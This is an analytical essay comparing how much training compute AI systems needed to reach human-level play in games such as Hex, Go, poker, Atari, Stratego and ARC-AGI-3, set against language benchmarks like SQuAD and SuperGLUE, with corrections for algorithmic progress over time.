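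On a larger board, agents also need more compute before they improve on random play at all. Jones reports that this compute grows by a factor of 4 with each step in board size, although the constants he fitted imply a factor closer to 2. Both factors are below the 7 for perfect play, so on a larger board agents start improving later and also need more compute to get from there to perfect play.

If the trend continued beyond 9 × 9, training to perfect play on a 14 × 14 board, a size people do play on, would take about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as BERT-Large. So depending on board size, the same rules could give a game that needs thousands of times less compute than reading comprehension or one that needs just as much. Jones found that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, but he could only check this up to 9 × 9.

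Perfect play is also a harder target than human level, and people probably fall further short of it as the board grows. If they fell short by an extra 250 points with each step in size, the compute needed for human level would rise only 7 ÷ 10^(250 ÷ 500), or 2.2 times, per step. Jones didn't test his agents against people, so his factor of 7 is probably an upper limit on how fast that compute grows.

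### The compute cost of a step in skill

At a slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, an agent needs 100 times as much compute to exceed a human standard by 1,000 points as to match it. It would then win about 997 of every 1,000 games against a player at that standard, instead of 500.

An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of their games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Training might therefore work by adding to a pool of strategies, but he says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

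Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a much shallower slope in two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Players try to line up their pieces in both, but they have at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, where each turn ends with rotating a quarter of the board. Playing strength still grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. On the Elo scale this is 400 × 0.55, or 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 1,000 points takes about 35,000 times as much compute. Zheng and colleagues measured similar slopes in StarPilot and Craftax. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope for Hex is so much steeper. One possible reason is that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth constant.

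In some board games, a larger network can even play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that agents for checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. In these games many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at those late positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more.

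DeepMind's Go results allow a rough check on a game that people play at the highest level. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The full version trained for 40 days, about 27 times as long, and finished 1,446 Elo points above that AlphaGo. If both versions used the same hardware, Elo in Go rises by about 1,000 points per tenfold increase in training compute, twice the slope in Hex. This estimate rests on only two points, from networks of different sizes, but it suggests that DeepMind could have reached the level of a world champion with less than 10²² FLOP, including self-play, instead of 2.3 × 10²³.

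### Exchanging training for search

Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. He let agents trained on the 9 × 9 board examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about 15 times less search, down to a minimum of one position per move. An agent that needs 225 positions per move (15²) could therefore play equally well examining only one position per move after about 100 times as much training.

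AlphaGo Zero's search used about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per move, enough to evaluate about 40,000 (15^3.9) positions. If each tenfold increase in training compute can replace a 15-fold increase in search, a network that played as well without search would need about 8,000 (10^3.9) times as much training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times the total for Grok 4.

The Elo slopes give a second estimate of how much training search replaces. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. Gaining those points through training instead would take about 18,000 times as much training at the Hex slope, but only 135 times as much at the rough slope for Go. The factor is very uncertain, but even at the lowest estimate, Go would need far more training compute than reading comprehension if neither system could search.

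### What drives the cost in each class of game

For a system that learns from its own play,

training compute ≈ games played × decisions per game × FLOP per decision

where the last term covers both choosing an action and learning from it. A system needs more games when there are more situations to learn about, when opponents can hide information, or when rewards are late or hard to find. Search and vision raise the FLOP per decision.

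*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares classes of games by how much hidden information they have, how long they last and whether players must cooperate. The next table draws on that comparison and adds game size, exploration and vision.

| Class of game | Main drivers of cost | Case | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small board games | Number of positions | Hex on a 9 × 9 board, perfect play | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
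| Chess and Go | Number of positions, search during training | AlphaZero at Go, with self-play | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Poker | Hidden information | Pluribus | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Atari | Vision, and exploration in a few games | DQN | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Real-time team games | Delayed rewards, hidden information, cooperation | OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Open three-dimensional worlds | Vision, exploration, delayed rewards | GOAT | 2.4 × 10²² |

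Vision takes a lot of compute because a network that processes screen images uses each parameter many times per step, as the Procgen agents' networks did. DQN also learned from pixels, but it has the smallest compute total in the table because its network was small and the Atari screen is simple.

The figure for open worlds is the hardest to interpret. GOAT's total training compute covers a large family of games, so it isn't the amount needed to match people at any particular one.

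### Poker for $144

Pluribus shows that a difficult game can require little training compute. It plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and even the two-player version has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to Yin and colleagues. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that training took eight days on one 64-core server, and they put the cost at about $144 of cloud computing.

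Brown and Sandholm first shrank the game. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 sizes at a time. During training, it also treats similar hands, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight, as the same.

It then learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program starts by playing at random. After each hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much that player would have won or lost by acting differently. Suppose the player called a bet and lost $200, when folding would have lost only $50. The program adds the difference, 150, to a running total called the regret for folding in that situation. In later hands, it chooses actions with high regret more often. Learning takes very little arithmetic because the program learns about many untried actions from each hand and doesn't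 run a neural network. During real games, Pluribus refines this rough strategy by searching.

Poker also has relatively little hidden information, because a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the most successful methods for such games need more compute as hidden information grows. In Stratego, players secretly arrange 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, which makes those methods impractical.

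Training compute also varies widely within poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus, an earlier system for two-player hold'em, took around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies. Pluribus took 12,400 for six-player hold'em, about 1,200 times fewer. Better algorithms evidently mattered more than the number of players.

### When exploration is the obstacle

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a pyramid of 24 rooms. It is small compared with Go or Dota 2, but reinforcement learning made little progress on it for years. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN scored zero after 200 million frames of training.

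Some games need far more compute because the agent rarely finds a reward to learn from. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, so 200 million frames of random play would contain about 400 rewards at most. The expected search time grows exponentially with the number of exact actions needed, so extra compute helps little. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of getting each action right, a sequence of 10 takes about 59,000 attempts on average and a sequence of 20 takes about 3.5 billion.

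Researchers gave agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. This worked for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object. But to finish the first level, the player has to save keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) concludes that its method could not do this kind of planning.

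In *Go-Explore* (2019), the agent remembers promising places, returns to one, and explores from there. This breaks a long sequence into short ones. With the same one-in-three chance per action, four stretches of 5 actions take about 4 × 3⁵, or 972 attempts, instead of 3.5 billion. Without any knowledge of the game, Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. When researchers supplied some knowledge, it averaged over 650,000.

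In *First return, then explore* (2020), a later version of Go-Explore beat the human record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge. A variant that learned to play its way back to places it had already reached ran on 16 machines with one graphics processor each. Programs went from failing at the game to superhuman scores without a giant training run, so the amount of compute used in earlier failed attempts is almost no evidence of how much the game requires.

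Exploration is an obstacle in strategy games too. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for an online game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent was rewarded only for the final result. On a full-size map the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never found the enemy base, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved.

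The agent learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information, in which self-play games lasted about 730 turns. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it was superhuman, coming first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beating the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.6 times BERT-Large's total, if the GPUs ran at 30% utilisation and were H200s, which the researchers used in smaller experiments.

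### Does a more complex game cost more?

Dota 2 looks far more complex than Go. Yin and colleagues estimate that a player makes about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, whereas AlphaZero's Go games averaged 146 moves. Dota 2 also involves hidden information and teamwork. If complexity determined how much training compute a game requires, OpenAI Five would have needed much more than the Go systems.

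Dota 2 did not take far more training compute than Go. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, is 1.6 times what AlphaZero used for Go when self-play is counted, and less than a third of what AlphaGo Zero used. Rerun, a later Dota 2 agent that OpenAI trained from scratch, took less than either Go system.

Search explains much of the difference. AlphaZero searched before every move in training, so each move took a great deal of compute, even though Go games are short. OpenAI Five chose its actions without search. OpenAI also made Dota 2 easier by limiting the choice of characters, supplying structured information instead of pixels, and rewarding intermediate achievements as well as winning. The compute totals also reflect the two laboratories' budgets.

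Stratego has 10⁵³⁵ possible game states, by an estimate cited in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compared with around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions in Go. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that existing search techniques could not handle the number of hidden arrangements. Sokota and colleagues report that DeepNash trained on 1,024 of Google's third-generation TPUs, for two to three months by one developer's recollection. At 30% utilisation, that comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to AlphaGo Zero's total even though Stratego has far more possible states.

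Sokota and colleagues then built a much stronger Stratego player, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. DeepNash had lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship. Ataraxos trained on 16 H100 chips for a week, plus 4 more for four days to learn to guess hidden pieces. At 30% utilisation, this is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a sixtieth of the compute used for DeepNash. The cost fell by more, about 500-fold, because newer chips also do more arithmetic per dollar.

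Ataraxos used less training compute than AlphaZero did for Go, even though it played 163 million games, 8 times as many, and each lasted about 9 times as many moves. It didn't search during training, and it did about 1,000 times less arithmetic per move. By the formula for training compute, its total was therefore less than a tenth of AlphaZero's. Ataraxos is also eight years newer, and some of the reduction comes from better algorithms.

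Greater complexity increases the compute needed when the game, the method and the target stay the same, as the Hex experiments show. Between different games, the choice of algorithm can easily affect compute more than complexity does.

### Which games might cost more than language?

Among champion-level systems, counting self-play, AlphaGo Zero used about 3.5 million times as much compute as Pluribus. They came out only two years apart, so their dates explain little of the difference. When all training is counted, the game system that used the most compute used 820 times as much as BERT-Large. In the average-adult band, where language took more, BERT-Large used 100,000 times as much as DQN. Compute therefore varies more among games than between games and language, and any average for games depends mostly on which games are in the sample.

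Small board games, poker and the easier Atari games aren't evidence that games take more training compute than language tasks. The cases in the table above all took less than a thousandth of BERT-Large's compute, and two of them reached champion level or perfect play.

Go is a borderline case for the claim that reaching human level takes more training compute in games than in language tasks. If DeepMind had stopped training its Go program at about the level of a world champion, it would have used about 30 times as much compute as BERT-Large but only a third as much as DeBERTa. The claim is much stronger if the Go program has to play without search.

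Real-time games such as StarCraft and Dota 2 are better candidates for needing more compute than language tasks. Rerun and AlphaStar took from 46 to about 720 times as much compute as BERT-Large, and from 0.5 to 8 times as much as DeBERTa. But these systems matched Grandmasters and world champions, not ordinary players. The Generals.io result suggests that a simpler game of this kind now takes far less compute, although part of the reduction comes from seven years of progress in algorithms.

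Games that combine long delays with difficult exploration could need the most training compute. The main evidence is the NetHack forecast of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which assumes that the learning method stays the same. That assumption may not hold, because a better way to explore removed most of the difficulty of Montezuma's Revenge.

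## How fast has the compute for a fixed level fallen in each domain?

A system's date matters because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less compute. Suppose a game system from 2017 and a language system from 2020 both reached human level with 10²² FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the language task threefold a year, that task would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2017, so it was the more demanding of the two. If progress is only 1.5-fold a year, the factor is 3.4. Any comparison across years therefore needs an estimate of how fast the required compute falls, and that rate may differ between games and language.

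### Savings from 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated how much less compute later systems needed to match earlier ones. For images, they trained several networks until each was as accurate as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. For the other tasks, they relied on published compute totals and learning curves.

| Task | Earlier and later system | Compute saving | Time between them |
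|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44-fold | 7 years |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| English–French translation | GNMT, transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, Rerun | 5-fold | 2 months |

The 61-fold saving is for the transformer relative to Seq2Seq, a Google translation system that took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller version of the transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train fully, and it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The compute needed for a fixed level of translation therefore fell almost fourfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold for images.

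The intervals for Go and Dota 2 are too short to give a yearly rate. A fivefold saving every two months would compound to more than 15,000-fold in a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that each result comes mostly from one research group, and they don't treat the two as comparable with the rates for images and translation.

A saving also looks larger if the earlier system trained for longer than necessary. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Part of the fivefold saving in Dota 2 did not come from better algorithms, because the game changed about every two weeks while OpenAI Five was training.

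These measurements start from the first success at a task, so they leave out the earlier progress that made it possible. Hernandez and Brown think that simply scaling up DQN to reach AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. It is therefore especially uncertain how much compute a task would have required before anyone had managed it.

### AlphaZero's eightfold saving

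In Go, the compute needed to reach AlphaGo Zero's level fell by a factor of about 8 with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's total compute was 4.4 times lower than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached the same level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the reduction is 4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000. Including self-play makes little difference, because the ratio of total compute is 4.4 with updates alone and about 5.5 with self-play, by the earlier count.

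The bigger problem is that the two numbers refer to different versions of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with the smaller version, which trained for three days. The compute total appears to be for the larger version, which trained for 40 days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the source of the totals, puts AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

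The three-day run was much smaller. It consisted of 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). At 146 moves per game, that is about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaZero had used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP when it reached the same level, so on these figures it used no less compute.

AlphaZero's total training compute is also in doubt. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version of the AlphaZero paper reports a Go run of 34 hours and 21 million games, while the second reports 13 days and 140 million games. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* also gives 13 days. The longer run implies an average of about 200 moves per game, close to the 211 used in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*

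If the later figures are right, AlphaZero's Go training took about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the 4.2 × 10²² implied by the first version. That would be more compute than OpenAI Five used, whereas the first version implies less. If AlphaZero still matched the three-day AlphaGo Zero at the same point in training, it would have needed about eight times as much compute to do so, but the published result is an eightfold saving. Whichever figures are right, that published saving is not good evidence of algorithmic progress in Go.

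### KataGo's savings

KataGo provides better evidence. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 V100 chips for about two weeks. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, using about one-fiftieth of the chip time. Wu found a similar ratio when he counted network evaluations, but he could not run the same test against AlphaZero itself. KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project.

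*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says KataGo reduced training compute by several orders of magnitude, which is more than Wu measured. It also reports that KataGo's later networks trained for over 15,000 V100-days, about 29 times the 513 that KataGo needed to beat ELF OpenGo. The extra training made KataGo stronger, so it isn't part of the compute needed to reach a fixed level.

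To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time. The technique that saved the most trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. This lets KataGo's network learn from a lost game which part of the board it misjudged, while AlphaZero's learns only that it lost. Without these predictions, KataGo took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

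KataGo also searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. This let it finish more games with the same compute and reduced the compute needed for a given level by a factor of 1.37. The factors for all the techniques multiply to about 9, including a factor of 2.6 from features specific to Go. Wu suspects the true product is higher, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

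The general techniques may save less compute in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best way to divide compute between finishing games and searching positions can differ between Go and chess.

At 30% utilisation, KataGo's 513 V100-days come to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, six times BERT-Large's total. Reaching human level took much less. Wu describes the agents from his two-day runs as similar in strength to human professionals when using search. Such a run took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP when estimated from chip time, or 4 × 10¹⁹ when estimated from the number of self-play evaluations. Both are below BERT-Large's 2.8 × 10²⁰. Wu also reports that several people had trained KataGo to strong amateur level within days on a single graphics card. Three days on a V100 would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

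### Fewer Atari frames, but not always less compute

Atari researchers usually measure efficiency in frames of play. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN learned each game from 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, was the first to outscore the human games tester in all 57 standard Atari games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster*, a DeepMind paper from 2022, reduced this to 390 million frames. Its agent used a larger network, so training FLOP probably fell less than 200-fold.

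Other researchers set a limit of 400,000 frames, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In 2021 EfficientZero beat the tester in the median game. It learned to predict how a game would unfold and searched through those predictions before acting. BBF, short for "bigger, better, faster", came close to the same level in 2023 without search. DreamerV3, also from 2023, learned a model of each game and trained inside it. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft, but its median score on the two-hour Atari test was about half the tester's.

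BBF shows that savings in frames can differ greatly from savings in FLOP. The next table compares BBF with the 2015 DQN, which played at a broadly similar level. In the table, learning from one example counts as three network evaluations.

| | DQN (2015) | BBF (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200 million | 400,000 |
| Actions, at four frames each | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Network updates | 12.5 million | 800,000 |
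| Examples, at 32 per update | 400 million | 25.6 million |
| FLOP per network evaluation | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| Learning compute (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

BBF used 500 times fewer frames than DQN but about six times as much compute. It updated its network eight times per action, while DQN made one update every four actions, and each evaluation of its network took about 90 times as much arithmetic. The table leaves out the compute BBF used during training to predict its own later internal states, which would raise its total.

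The two-hour test encourages this because it limits play but not compute. BBF's total therefore doesn't show that Atari has become harder to learn with little compute. The 2015 DQN used 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which still sets a much lower upper limit on the compute needed. That is about ten times OpenAI's count for the 2013 version, and BERT-Large used about 12,500 times as much as the 2015 DQN.

### How fast is progress in language?

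In a widely cited 2024 estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of language modelling falls threefold a year. They put the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for other improvements, the total was still below 100.

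They think most of the missing savings appear only at large scale. The main example is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew. They were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, and the fitted curves give 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, adds a factor of 3.7.

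These two changes make up 88% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope of the curves would change the estimate a lot.

If this is right, no single yearly rate fits every comparison. Modern transformers seem to become more efficient relative to LSTMs as they get larger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer may stay constant at only about twofold. Estimating the compute a 2020 transformer's result would have needed in 2018, when transformers already existed, therefore takes a smaller correction than estimating it for 2015.

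Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found slower progress at small scale. They trained models using combinations of public training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the product of the separate reductions. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text too.

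In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives a much higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate covers all training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. He accepts that scale explains part of the progress, but notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

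Some of the compute savings from data depend on larger models that have already been trained. DistilBERT learned to imitate BERT and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Counting such savings as progress is like leaving the compute for Stockfish's labels out of a chess model's total, but the omitted amount is far larger here.

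### Moving pairs of systems to the same date

The table below keeps each game system at its own date and adjusts the language system to match, because only language has estimates of progress based on many systems. With a yearly saving of *r*,

adjusted language compute = original compute × r^(years by which the language system came later)

A language system that came earlier has a negative number of years, so its compute falls.

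| Game system | Language system | Years later | Unadjusted ratio (game ÷ language) | r = 1.57 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 version | BERT-Large | 3.7 | 1/12,500 | 1/66,000 | 1/730,000 | 1/63 million |
| KataGo, professional strength | BERT-Large | −1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6 |
| KataGo, stronger than ELF OpenGo | BERT-Large | −1 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 59 |
| AlphaStar | DeBERTa | 1.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

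The tenfold rate suits these pairs least because it includes recent advances in teaching models to reason. The two lower rates are closer to what researchers have found for pretraining, which used nearly all of BERT-Large's and DeBERTa's compute.

For Atari, the correction widens the gap. BERT-Large's developers had a bigger budget, but reading at its level would have taken even more compute in 2015. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the adjustment is a factor of 58. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, so 58 isn't implausible. But the correction is too large if the recurrent networks that passed SQuAD's exact-match baseline before BERT-Large used much less compute than it did.

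In Go, the result depends on how strong the program has to be. At professional strength, KataGo used one to about two times as much compute as the adjusted BERT-Large. That difference is well within the error of the estimates, and an estimate based on the count of self-play evaluations would be lower still for KataGo. The stronger KataGo used 9 to 18 times as much as BERT-Large at the two lower rates, so a gap remains when the Go program has to be superhuman. Most of the drop from AlphaGo Zero's unadjusted ratio of 820 to KataGo's 6 comes from stopping training sooner, not from KataGo's better methods.

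For StarCraft, the gap shrinks from 7.7 times to between 2.1 and 4.5 times, and it would reverse if the compute needed fell tenfold each year. T5-11B, which came out within days of AlphaStar, makes such a high rate unlikely. At that rate, matching DeBERTa in 2019 would have taken 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 12 times what T5-11B used to come within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE. The two lower rates imply 1.4 to 3 times T5-11B's compute. Errors in the compute estimates could explain a gap of 2.1 to 4.5 times, even before allowing for AlphaStar's higher skill band.

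## What happens when one general model does both language tasks and games?

A single model that does both tasks removes the need to correct for dates, because all its results come from the same training. If it reaches human level at reading but not at a game, its training compute was enough for reading but, with that training method, not for the game. If it reaches human level at both, its total training compute is only an upper limit on what each task needed, and doesn't show which needed more. The most informative models are therefore those that reach human level in only one of the two domains.

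### General models at familiar games

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early example of a single network that did both, using 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, describe photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It treated words, pixels and button presses as tokens to predict. Training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, but its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

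That fits the earlier comparison of DQN with BERT-Large, in which Atari took less compute than reading. But about 85% of Gato's training mix came from games and other control tasks, so little of its training was on language. Gato also learned Atari by imitating specialised agents, and its compute total excludes the compute used to train those agents.

Models trained mainly on text, by contrast, are stronger at language tasks than at games. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle site opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, was commentating and guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200 and Grok 4 at about 800, both typical of casual players. On GPQA Diamond, the science test on which specialists average about 70%, o3 had scored 83%.

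The searchless chess model reached grandmaster level in fast games after 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than Grok 4's total. Grok 4's training compute was more than enough for chess, but its developers used it for other things. A general model may play a game badly because it had little practice, so poor chess play doesn't show that chess needs more compute than science questions.

General models have also finished long video games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but its first full run took more than 800 hours, with help from software that read the game's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen. However, the web has many Pokémon guides, so a model trained on them starts with much of the information a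 new player would have to discover.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model against people

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) removes that advantage by using new games. The foundation's own studio made 135 of them, of which 110 are private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

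The Foundation paid ten members of the public to try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 in this sense. The typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. The test stops a model at five times the human number, and completing a level at that limit earns 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that matched the human figure on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. With twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%. Models get a little extra credit for beating the human figure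 on a level, but the total can't exceed 100%.

A score of 100% is well above what an average adult achieves, because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed it. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI was defending its own model's score, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure, but the scoring rule guarantees that the average is below 100%. On the skill bands used for other games, a model that scores around 50% has reached the level of the average adult.

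ARC-AGI-3 also tests a different ability from Go or SQuAD. A Go program can practise Go for weeks before its match, while a model in ARC-AGI-3 has to learn each game during the test. The closest comparison outside games is ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, which uses similar coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-2, the model infers a rule from a few examples and doesn't have to act to get information.

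### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table below gives scores from 2026. The launch scores come from the Foundation's paper. The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other later scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software. The adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

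| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize lists the model's 97.7% score without naming the setup, but it is too high to be from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the setups differ. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two months.

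GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but it did far worse than an ordinary person at games that people finish in minutes. By September, this unevenness had mostly disappeared. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels.

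The launch scores would be far stronger evidence than any pair of specialised systems has provided that games need more compute than language tasks, but only if the models failed because they had too little training. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1% in March. If its training took at least as much compute as Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used more than 19,000 times as much as DeBERTa, which passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, and still couldn't play new games as well as an average adult.

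### Memory

Much of the failure came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. According to OpenAI, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells and takes up roughly one character per cell, so the model could see only about the last 40 screens, while a single late level can take a person 50 actions.

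OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized earlier text instead of deleting it. With no change in training compute, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Remembering what it had learned also helped GPT-6 Astra more than thinking longer about each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one.

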